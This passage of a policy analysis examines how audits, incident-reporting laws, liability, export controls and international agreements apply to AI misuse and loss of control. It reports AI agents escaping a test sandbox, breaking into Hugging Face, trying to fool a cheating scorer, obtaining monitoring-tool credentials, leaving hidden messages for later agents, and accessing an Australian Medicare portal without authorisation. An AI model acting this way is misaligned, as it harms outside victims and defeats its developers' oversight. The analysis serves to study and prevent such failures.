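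Some preparations take longer than the buffer, likely including laws on DNA screening, new vaccines and replacement of old hospital equipment. If a defence takes 12 months to set up and the lag is four months, society is exposed for eight months, and a new generation of models will have started another lag before the work is finished. The solution is to start preparing before the ability appears, using forecasts and test results, so that the buffer is only the last stage of preparation.

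For misuse, Toner's argument still holds up well against a policy that only tries to prevent a capability from spreading. With a lag this short, such a policy fails within months unless governments control open release everywhere. Restrictions and preparation also support each other, because each month of delay is worth more when defenders use it. But if a capability lets a small group start an epidemic, even a well-used delay may leave too much risk, so the case for withholding the weights remains strong.

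The buffer also helps somewhat with loss of control in open models. If closed agents exceed their instructions in a new way in January, companies that plan to run an open model of similar ability in May can adjust permissions and monitoring first, but only if the closed model's developer reports what happened.

An AI system that acts before release leaves defenders no such buffer. The buffer begins when the public or the government learns of a new ability, but a model can use that ability on its first day in training. Hugging Face had to defend itself against a prototype that OpenAI had not announced, so only the defences already in place could help. Any warning would have had to come from inside OpenAI, where the first signs of trouble had appeared two months earlier.

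## Outside audits, incident reports and liability

Possible targets can prepare for a new danger only if they hear about it, and in July the earliest warnings stayed inside OpenAI. Three tools could change that. Audits let outsiders check whether a developer keeps its promises. Incident-reporting rules require the developer to tell a public body when something goes wrong. Liability makes the developer pay compensation or face punishment for harm.

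### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor who covers both misuse and loss of control needs two sets of evidence. Most evidence of misuse is in the service that customers use, but loss of control can begin in training runs and tests that don't involve customers.

| Question | Evidence on misuse | Evidence on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Do the safeguards work? | Results of sending planted dangerous requests through the customer filters | Results of planting unauthorised actions among internal agents' work to see whether monitoring catches them |
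| Who or what has access? | Identity checks, bans and the list of customers exempt from filters | Each group of agents' permissions, passwords and network routes |
| What has already gone wrong? | Reports of abuse and what staff did about them | Agents' logs, alerts and the name of whoever decided to carry on |
| Where did the problem come from? | The methods attackers used | Training records, including which behaviour earned rewards |

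An auditor who checked OpenAI only for misuse at the end of June 2026 might have seen the customer filters pass every test, but OpenAI had switched those filters off for its hacking tests. An auditor who asked for recent alerts and the decisions that followed would have found the warning of 27 June and the advice to continue.

Nobody can read every log, so auditors have to sample. If a company's agents complete 100,000 runs and 50 of them include an unauthorised action, an auditor who reads 1,000 logs at random has about a 39% chance of finding at least one of the 50. Auditors should therefore also select runs that are more likely to have problems, such as those where the task was impossible, network traffic was unusual or an alert was dismissed.

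The auditor also has to choose which records to examine. OpenAI controlled that choice when Wijk and colleagues investigated the July intrusion, and their investigation did not cover safeguards or training. An audit on the same terms would miss half of the evidence on loss of control.

### Illinois, the White House accord and embedded evaluators

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

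According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, regulation is shifting from reliance on developers' own documents to independent verification. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill, lists rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing audit results. Developers' safety frameworks must cover the risks of internal use, so an audit can extend beyond the products customers see.

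The audit has two weaknesses as a check on loss of control. One is that the auditor judges the company largely against a framework the company wrote. If the framework doesn't say who must stop a test after an alert, an auditor may find the company fully compliant even if nobody there can stop one. The other is timing. At OpenAI, 64 days passed between the first sign of trouble and the intrusion. An auditor who visits on one random day a year has about an 18% chance of arriving during a period that long. A later visit would still uncover what happened, which could prevent a repeat but not the first intrusion.

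Illinois' frontier AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The White House accord should bring in auditors about a year earlier. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the event on 29 September. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), the companies promised internal controls to track what their AI can do, teams to run those controls, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams. They agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. The committee will assess whether they comply with the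 accord and should meet by 31 January 2027.

President Trump calls the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Its effect on loss of control is also unclear. Controls that track capability help with both problems, but OpenAI already knew its July agents were good at hacking. It missed how they were behaving and what an earlier alert meant. The accord's auditors would need agents' logs and records of staff decisions to find that kind of failure.

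Evaluators who work inside a company all year could solve the timing problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI. An evaluator inside OpenAI in June could have questioned the decision to continue before the test ended, but only with access to training and testing and permission to warn somebody outside the company. Embedding evaluators helps less against misuse, because outsiders can already test a released model's filters from ordinary accounts.

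Embedded evaluators may also come to see the company's habits as normal, especially if they hope to work there later. Rotating them regularly would help, but it would require training more people to understand the company's systems.

### What developers have to report

An audit is a scheduled check, while an incident report should arrive soon after something goes wrong. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

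1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changing or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

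The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The duty applies whether or not the model has been released, and the reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Illinois keeps the 24-hour rule but shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

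The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets four deadlines for reporting incidents, ranging from 2 days for the most serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

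The first report under the Code covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. The Commission issued a standard form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

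### The July intrusion, trigger by trigger

The table shows how each trigger applies to the Hugging Face intrusion, assuming that the models involved exceed California's computing threshold. Time runs from 20 July, when OpenAI realised that the intruders were its own agents.

| Trigger | Met in July? | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| **California:** interference with weights that results in death or injury | No, because there was no reported injury | – |
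| **California:** harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) | No reported harm on that scale | – |
| **California:** loss of control causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury | – |
| **California:** deception of the developer, outside a test designed to elicit it | Arguable | 4 August |
| **EU:** serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (2 days) | No sign of it | – |
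| **EU:** serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and copying of weights (5 days) | Yes, if the Code covers the models | 25 July |
| **EU:** death (10 days) | No | – |
| **EU:** serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law (15 days) | Unclear; depends partly on whose data the agents took | 4 August |

Three of California's clauses do not apply because nobody was hurt and the damage was too small. The first is particularly strange, because even if the agents had copied the prototype's weights to a computer nobody could find, it would not have applied until somebody was injured.

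The deception clause has three conditions, all open to dispute. The agents tried to fool an automated scorer that they expected would fail them for cheating. The scorer is arguably a form of monitoring, although its purpose is to grade a test, not to restrain a model. The agents' escape from the sandbox more clearly subverted OpenAI's controls, but they used software flaws to get out, which isn't obviously deception.

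The exclusion for tests covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. The remaining condition, increased catastrophic risk, is probably the easiest to meet, since the agents had shown they could attack a real company through unknown flaws. A cautious lawyer would report the incident, but a less cautious one could argue that reporting isn't required.

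The EU Code's five-day trigger fits much better, because the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and this trigger requires no injury and has no exception for tests. Most of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI never put on the market, and it is unsettled whether the Code covers such internal use. But about one in twenty ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and the Code also counts indirect involvement.

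Neither rule would have made the intrusion public sooner, because OpenAI announced it on 21 July. Both reporting deadlines run from when the company discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time than a careful one. A better rule would set the deadline from when the company knew, or reasonably should have known, about the incident.

Reporting could have made more difference in June if a law had made the events behind the 27 June alert reportable. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, but Illinois's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the attack started. A regulator could then have asked why the test was continuing.

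However, none of the existing triggers clearly covers those events, because the agents had only probed OpenAI's own network. Under the EU Code, the events were probably a near miss, a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Developers don't have to report a near miss by itself, but they include data on near misses when they report a connected serious incident, and a near miss can oblige them to reassess their safety framework.

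The October 2026 definition from the NSA and two other agencies is based on what an agent does without instructions. It would be a better starting point for loss of control because it requires neither injury nor deception. The agencies' practices are voluntary, but legislators could put the same definition into law with a short deadline.

The EU trigger again covers more cases of misuse. If a criminal uses a model to steal $100 million from a bank, the damage is far below California's catastrophic threshold, and no other Californian clause obviously applies. The Code would treat a serious cyberattack as reportable whether a criminal or an AI agent began it, so the developer would not have to determine which one did within five days.

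### Late notice in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI says it learned of this only in August and found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It notified the government on 10 September. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister responsible for technology, said incident reports should be timely, thorough and correctly addressed, and that OpenAI's did not meet this standard.

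At least 72 days therefore passed between the access and the notice, and OpenAI knew about the access for 10 to 40 of those days. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly automated digest of news reports, adds that the notice went to a low-level public email inbox. Services Australia, the agency that received it, then took four days to investigate and inform the national cyber agency.

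Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor, but the delay could have done much more harm. *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the government took the portal offline only after it learned of the flaw. Late notice of a loss of control therefore gave human attackers more time to use the same way in. If the agent had reached patient records, the patients would have gone more than two months without knowing. Delay also makes an investigation harder, because systems may routinely overwrite old logs.

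California's law would not have helped, even if the case had met one of its triggers. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the state may pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or state agencies. The text doesn't mention foreign governments or victims. Under the EU Code, reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. Neither requires the developer to tell the organisation whose computers its agent entered. A reporting law for agents should require this, because the victim is the one who can fix the vulnerability.

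On 10 November the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the case and accepted them all. They include mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, which would cover both problems before an injury occurs. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to report them.

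The government also plans to create an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, and its AI Safety Institute would assess models independently, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. According to HeadTopics, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, and agencies will get clearer rules for passing reports on. The length of the reporting period was still unknown in November. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. It has not released the full review, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations address all its findings.

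### Emergency plans for attackers and for running systems

Under OpenAI's incident response plan, staff judge an event's severity, contain it, look for the root cause and decide whether the law requires a report. The first steps of such a plan must work for both misuse and loss of control, because a victim usually can't tell at first whether a person sent the AI agents. Those steps are to isolate affected machines, replace exposed passwords, preserve the logs and warn others who use the same software.

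If the attacker is human, the developer then suspends the person's accounts, looks for other accounts that the same group controls, and gives the records to the police. The attacker may return under a new name or use a stolen copy of the model. But he risks losing money and freedom, and may stop once investigators have identified him.

An agent is unlikely to stop for those reasons, so the developer must find and shut down every copy, which requires an accurate list of the versions it is running. OpenAI overlooked one version of its July prototype for several days after shutting down the rest. Responders also have to remove anything that could restart the problem, since later agents at OpenAI and AISI found messages or accounts that earlier ones had left.

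Staff need a communication channel that the agents can't read. During the July intrusion, agents could obtain credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a plan that relied on that tool might have failed. Investigators also need a way to analyse logs without using the model under suspicion, even if this is slower.

Gruetzemacher's distinction between accidents and adversarial cases helps decide who acts. An automatic cut-off can deal with an accident, but if a system works around the cut-off, a person must have authority to disconnect much more, including work the company values. If a copy of the system is running on rented computers elsewhere, the developer's shutdown control can't stop it. Governments should settle in advance who can order a cloud company to suspend the copy and how quickly the company must respond.

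Victims also need to reach the right developer. Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, but OpenAI took four more days to realise that its agents were responsible. With a shared list of emergency contacts, a victim could ask every major developer on the first day whether the attack came from its systems. The list would cost little, would help trace criminals who use those companies' models, and would give developers a better place than a public inbox to send their own warnings.

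### Why criminal law looks for a person

A court can't try an AI agent, and hacking laws usually require a knowing break-in. No one at OpenAI appears to have intended either the Hugging Face break-in or the Medicare one. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime in the Medicare case and had not begun a criminal investigation. Albanese didn't answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

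American prosecutors are also focusing on human wrongdoing. The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026. Its founding memorandum, quoted in National Law Review, names foreign states, transnational criminal organisations and "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct". This wording covers a developer only if it has acted unlawfully, and an accidental break-in by its AI agents may not qualify.

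This focus suits misuse, where the task force can coordinate investigations that involve several offices. The task force may also indirectly affect loss of control, because it will write guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate a company's compliance measures. Developers may then tighten their internal controls to look better if they are ever investigated. National Law Review also warns that requiring prosecutors to notify the task force before opening investigations or seeking charges could slow them down.

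The Australian review suggested a different kind of offence, "failure to prevent". A company would be guilty if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm.

In a case like the July intrusion, the argument would be over whether OpenAI took reasonable steps. Its isolation of the agents would count in its favour, while the missing monitors and the decision to continue after an alert would count against it. The offence might also apply when a model carries out a criminal's attack, although a developer with well-tested filters would have a good defence. Legislators would need to define "reasonable steps" fairly precisely, or companies won't know what to do and juries will have to decide afterwards what was reasonable.

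### What civil liability would add

Civil law lets victims claim compensation without proving that anyone intended the harm. In a negligence claim, the victim generally has to show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it and caused the loss. Many legal systems apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, which means the company has to pay even if it was careful.

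Liability would help more with loss of control than with misuse. When a criminal uses a model, the developer can argue that the criminal's choice caused the harm. The developer can't make that argument when an agent breaks into another company during the developer's own test. Cases involving a customer's agent are harder because the developer trained the model but the customer chose its task and permissions. A court might have to divide the loss between them.

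Negligence law would still leave gaps, because courts in many common-law countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, and much of the cost of an intrusion is staff time and lost business. Legislators could remove the doubt by making developers liable for unauthorised intrusions by agents they run themselves.

Suppose, as an invented example, that better monitoring costs a developer $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a break-in from 10% to 2%. Each break-in costs the developer $10 million and outsiders $40 million. The monitoring prevents 8% × $50 million = $4 million in expected losses a year, so it is worth buying for society as a whole. Whether it is worth buying for the developer depends on how much of the outsiders' losses the developer has to pay.

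| Who bears the outsiders' losses | Developer's expected saving per year | Does the developer gain from monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| The outsiders | 8% × $10 million = $0.8 million | No |
| The developer, every time | 8% × $50 million = $4 million | Yes |
| The developer, but victims trace only one break-in in four | 8% × $20 million = $1.6 million | No |

Without reports and logs, victims may never learn whose agent attacked them, and liability loses much of its effect. But liability can discourage reporting if every report becomes evidence for a lawsuit. The EU Code deals with this partly by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and Australia's proposed protection for prompt reporters has a similar purpose. Such protection should shield reporters from the penalty for the incident but not from the victim's claim.

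A company also can't pay more compensation than its assets and insurance allow, so liability is best suited to incidents on the scale of the July intrusion. The threat of a lawsuit adds little to the threat of the disaster itself if that disaster would bankrupt the developer, and after a permanent loss of control there may be no courts to hear a claim.

### Cost, secrecy and weak auditors

The burden of audits and reports seems manageable for the companies concerned, although developers can object that the work takes skilled people away from safety. If Illinois uses California's $500 million revenue threshold, an audit costing a hypothetical and deliberately high $5 million would take at most 1% of a covered company's annual revenue. Overlapping rules are a better reason for complaint, since three American states and the EU already have their own and Australia plans more. California allows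 its emergency office to accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own, but no such federal rule exists yet.

Outside audits make secrets harder to keep, because any auditor could leak valuable research or be recruited by a spy. Developers can reduce this risk by having auditors test models and read logs on the company's premises. Auditors who work this way seldom need a copy of the weights.

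Too much secrecy also keeps developers from learning from each other's incidents. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year. The first such report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Totals could show legislators whether incidents are becoming more common, but they wouldn't prompt another developer to check its shared services for a hidden message board.

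Regulators could share technical details with developers and defenders immediately and publish them once the affected companies have fixed the flaws. They could publish facts about people and decisions, such as who received an alert and why a test continued, before the flaws are fixed. These facts are of little use to attackers and are often the most useful ones for preventing another loss of control.

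The most serious objection is that auditors will be weak. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, and a favourable report may reassure people who should be worried. The EU Code defines an independent outsider as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An auditor that gets most of its income from a few large AI clients would struggle to meet that definition. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and collect the fee from the developer. It could also test auditors by having a few known faults planted in the systems they examine and counting how many they find.

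Better incentives won't create expertise, though. The Australian Computer Society asked where Australia would find the people to carry out its government's plan, and wants clear requirements for those who test models and investigate incidents. Until there are enough of these specialists, audits should focus on questions that an experienced security auditor can already answer, such as whether anyone followed up on an alert.

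Employees can partly make up for weak auditors because they see what happens between audits. SB 53 forbids retaliation against covered employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Davis Wright Tremaine says Illinois goes further on internal reporting. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter asked for a dedicated channel to the AI Office that would allow anonymous communication.

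California's law protects employees who report a problem only if they have reasonable grounds to connect it with a catastrophe or a breach of the act. The same limit weakens its incident triggers. An OpenAI employee worried about agents exchanging messages in late May would have needed such grounds to be protected. Protecting reports of any serious unauthorised action by a model would cost the state very little and would cover people who notice a problem while it is still small.

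## Export controls, competition and agreements to slow development

The Medicare case crossed a border, but governments wrote most of their cross-border security rules for a different problem. They use export controls and non-proliferation agreements to keep dangerous capabilities away from rival states, terrorists and criminals, and assume that whoever already has such a capability can control it.

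These tools usually work by restricting a physical ingredient. Governments track enriched uranium to limit nuclear weapons and certain chemicals to limit chemical weapons. This approach fits AI models badly because one model can do thousands of different jobs and people can send its weights abroad as a file. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on dual-use exports that 42 countries recognise, covers some software but exempts software that is generally available to the public, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*. Chips are easier to count, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

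### What the chip controls check

American chip policy moved in two directions during 2026. In January the Commerce Department relaxed its rule on selling China the H200, a powerful chip from the American company Nvidia, and similar or weaker chips. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such exports, but now they decide case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists what an exporter must certify, including that:

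- the exports will not delay orders from customers in the United States;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers;
- the buyer will screen its own users, so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will confirm what the chips can do before they leave the country.

In November the department closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access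 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

This limit makes it hard for a Chinese company to train a leading model on rented chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that, 750 chips would need more than 10 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. The limit does much less to stop anyone from using a model that already exists. If one copy of a large open-weight model needs eight chips, 750 chips can run more than 90 copies continuously.

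Chip controls mainly delay misuse by rival states that want to develop their own models for hacking or weapons research. They do less to stop criminal groups, which need far fewer chips. The November rule also removed a Biden-era export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Officials had never enforced that control, but without it the protection of weights depends even more on developers' own security.

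### What the controls leave untouched at home

Export rules did not affect OpenAI's tests in July, because an American company was running its own models. The January rule may slightly increase the risk inside the United States, because it gives American customers priority for chips, which lets American developers run more agents. That raises the expected number of loss-of-control events unless developers also make each run safer.

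Export controls should reduce the number of runs in China and therefore the chance of a loss of control there. That benefit would shrink if developers short of chips cut back on monitoring, which takes a lot of computing power.

### Does a lead buy caution?

Supporters of export controls can argue that these measures indirectly reduce the risk of loss of control, because a developer well ahead of its rivals can stop to fix a problem and still be ahead. A developer four months ahead would use up about 12% of its lead in a two-week pause, while one a week ahead would fall behind. Critics reply that trying to secure a lead starts a race, and that people in a race skip precautions.

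Both sides can cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This supports the idea that a lead makes it easier for a developer to be cautious. It is also good evidence that competition makes developers less cautious, because a company known for its concern about safety withdrew a promise that had applied whether or not it was ahead.

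Export controls can't give Anthropic that kind of lead, though. They widen the gap between American and Chinese companies, but they don't stop Anthropic's American rivals, OpenAI and Google, from buying chips. The lead over China isn't secure either. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A gap that small gives both countries a reason to hurry.

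Export controls also provoke retaliation. China restricted exports of rare earth materials in 2023 in response to American, Japanese and Dutch measures. In November 2026 its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures again, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work between July and September 2026 despite intense competition, which counts against the claim that competition removes all caution. OpenAI interrupted some of its training for two weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported, and again for 11 days in September. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

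However, the pauses came after break-ins or alarming test results, lasted only weeks, and ended when the companies chose. They are good evidence that a developer will stop for urgent repairs, but weak evidence that it would wait six months for safety research to catch up when a rival might overtake it.

### *Superintelligence Strategy*: deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines deterrence, non-proliferation and competition in one plan. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

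The non-proliferation part targets terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track every advanced chip, protect model weights and encourage companies to block malicious users. To stay competitive, states would make chips domestically, adopt AI in their armed forces and set legal limits on what AI agents may do.

Between great powers, the plan relies on deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. It works in four steps:

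1. A state considers a project that might give it lasting dominance over the others.
2. It expects its rivals to find out, through spying or inspections.
3. It also expects them to sabotage the project, starting with secret interference in training and moving up, if necessary, to open cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres.
4. It therefore decides not to try.

This plan gives more attention to loss of control than most security strategies do. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways it could happen. Society might hand over one decision after another to AI until it can't take them back, somebody might deliberately release a dangerous AI agent, or AI systems that do AI research might improve faster than people can follow. They think that running such automated research at full speed would probably end in a loss of control, and they fear that governments in an AI race might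 accept a risk of losing control above 10%. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere.

MAIM applies to this danger because a rival's superintelligence project threatens other states whether it escapes its makers or obeys them, so they have a reason to stop it without working out which is more likely. Few other tools apply so evenly to misuse and loss of control. But MAIM is only credible against enormous projects. No government would bomb a data centre over several hundred agents in a hacking test, and governments probably wouldn't have known about the agents, since OpenAI itself took about a week to learn what they had done.

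*Against racing to AGI* (2025) shares the concern about a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* but criticises its reliance on deterrence. It argues that deterrence could slow development but probably couldn't stop it permanently, and that threats of sabotage could escalate into military conflict. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* agrees that the standoff shouldn't last for decades. To reduce the danger, it recommends that states make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, and that they build large data centres far from cities.

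Protecting model weights conflicts with MAIM. A developer that achieved SL5, RAND's highest security level, would keep out thieves, but also most of the spies and saboteurs on whom MAIM depends. Governments can't fully have both MAIM and protection from theft, and protection from theft has the more certain benefit.

Sabotage might also cause the loss of control it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tampering with training data and weights, but the resulting model may behave in ways its developer can't predict. An attack on a data centre could disable the monitoring of AI agents and leave the agents running.

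### Why rivals might agree about loss of control

States have little reason to limit misuse by their own agencies. When an intelligence service uses a model to break into a rival's network, it gains at the rival's expense. A loss of control usually benefits no state, because an agent that escapes from an American company can damage American hospitals as easily as Chinese ones.

An example with invented values shows when this shared interest is enough to prevent a race. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. Getting ahead is worth 10 to a state, falling behind is worth −10, and a loss of control is worth −100 to each state. If both race and nothing goes wrong, neither gets ahead. The table gives one state's expected result for different chances that a state causes a loss of control by racing.

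| What the two states do | 5% chance per racing state | 20% chance per racing state |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| This state races alone | +4.5 | −12 |
| Only its rival races | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −9.75 | −36 |

At a risk of 5%, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Only an agreement they can enforce would stop them. At a risk of 20%, each does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so they don't need an agreement. With these values, the better choice switches from racing to holding back at a risk of roughly 10%.

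A government acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may be far off. If it thinks the risk is 5%, it will race even if the true figure is 20%. Sharing test results and incident reports could therefore prevent a race without a treaty, by convincing both governments that the danger is high. If the evidence were reassuring, sharing it could instead encourage a race.

The shared interest weakens further when nobody can tell an accident from an attack. If China found American AI agents in its power grid, the United States could claim that they had escaped from a test, and China would have no easy way to check. Even an honest report has a drawback, because it reveals what a country's newest models can do.

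### Calls to pace development

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies called for slower development in a letter known as "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei made a similar case in a September essay. According to War on the Rocks, both call for capabilities to advance at a pace that lets safety research, testing and governance keep up. Besides the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised to accept, Amodei proposed that companies coordinate the pace of progress and that governments cooperate worldwide, neither of which Anthropic can bring about alone. Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing developers, endorsed the essay, which is consistent with the idea that each company would prefer to slow down if the others did too.

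Slower development would give developers more time to improve their monitoring and defenders more time to prepare for each new ability. But if companies delayed only their releases, this would do little about loss of control, because they would still be running AI agents internally as before.

War on the Rocks warns that the new calls could become "performative restraint", in which companies announce voluntary limits but decide for themselves what is dangerous and how fast to go. It compares them with a March 2023 open letter in which thousands of people called for a pause that never happened. The comparison is a little harsh, since OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026. But the companies set the terms of those pauses, and neither their rivals nor the public could check them.

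Coordination between companies would probably need government help, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. The American government shows little interest in helping. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). VOA reports that he also doesn't want to share the country's technological lead with China.

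### The dialogue between the United States and China

The two governments have nevertheless started to discuss the risks. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by the end of November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

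In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expects the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

The clearest result since October came from the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Chinese state media gave a more general account. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains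 under human control.

As Bessent describes it, the agreement addresses loss of control but does little about misuse, because an officer may still order any attack that AI helped to plan. Its value depends on how carefully people review what the AI proposes. The agreement also doesn't cover civilian companies, where most of the known incidents of 2026 began.

An incident channel would be more relevant to those cases, but the two governments need to agree on what to report. VOA's experts suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely one is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company,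 Triolo's threshold would have covered the July intrusion, but Chan's probably would not.

Triolo adds that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, only some states have such rules. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with Chinese and British co-leads, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

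The dispute over chips has not ended the talks so far. Washington released its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China objected, but still promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

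### How to verify a limit on training

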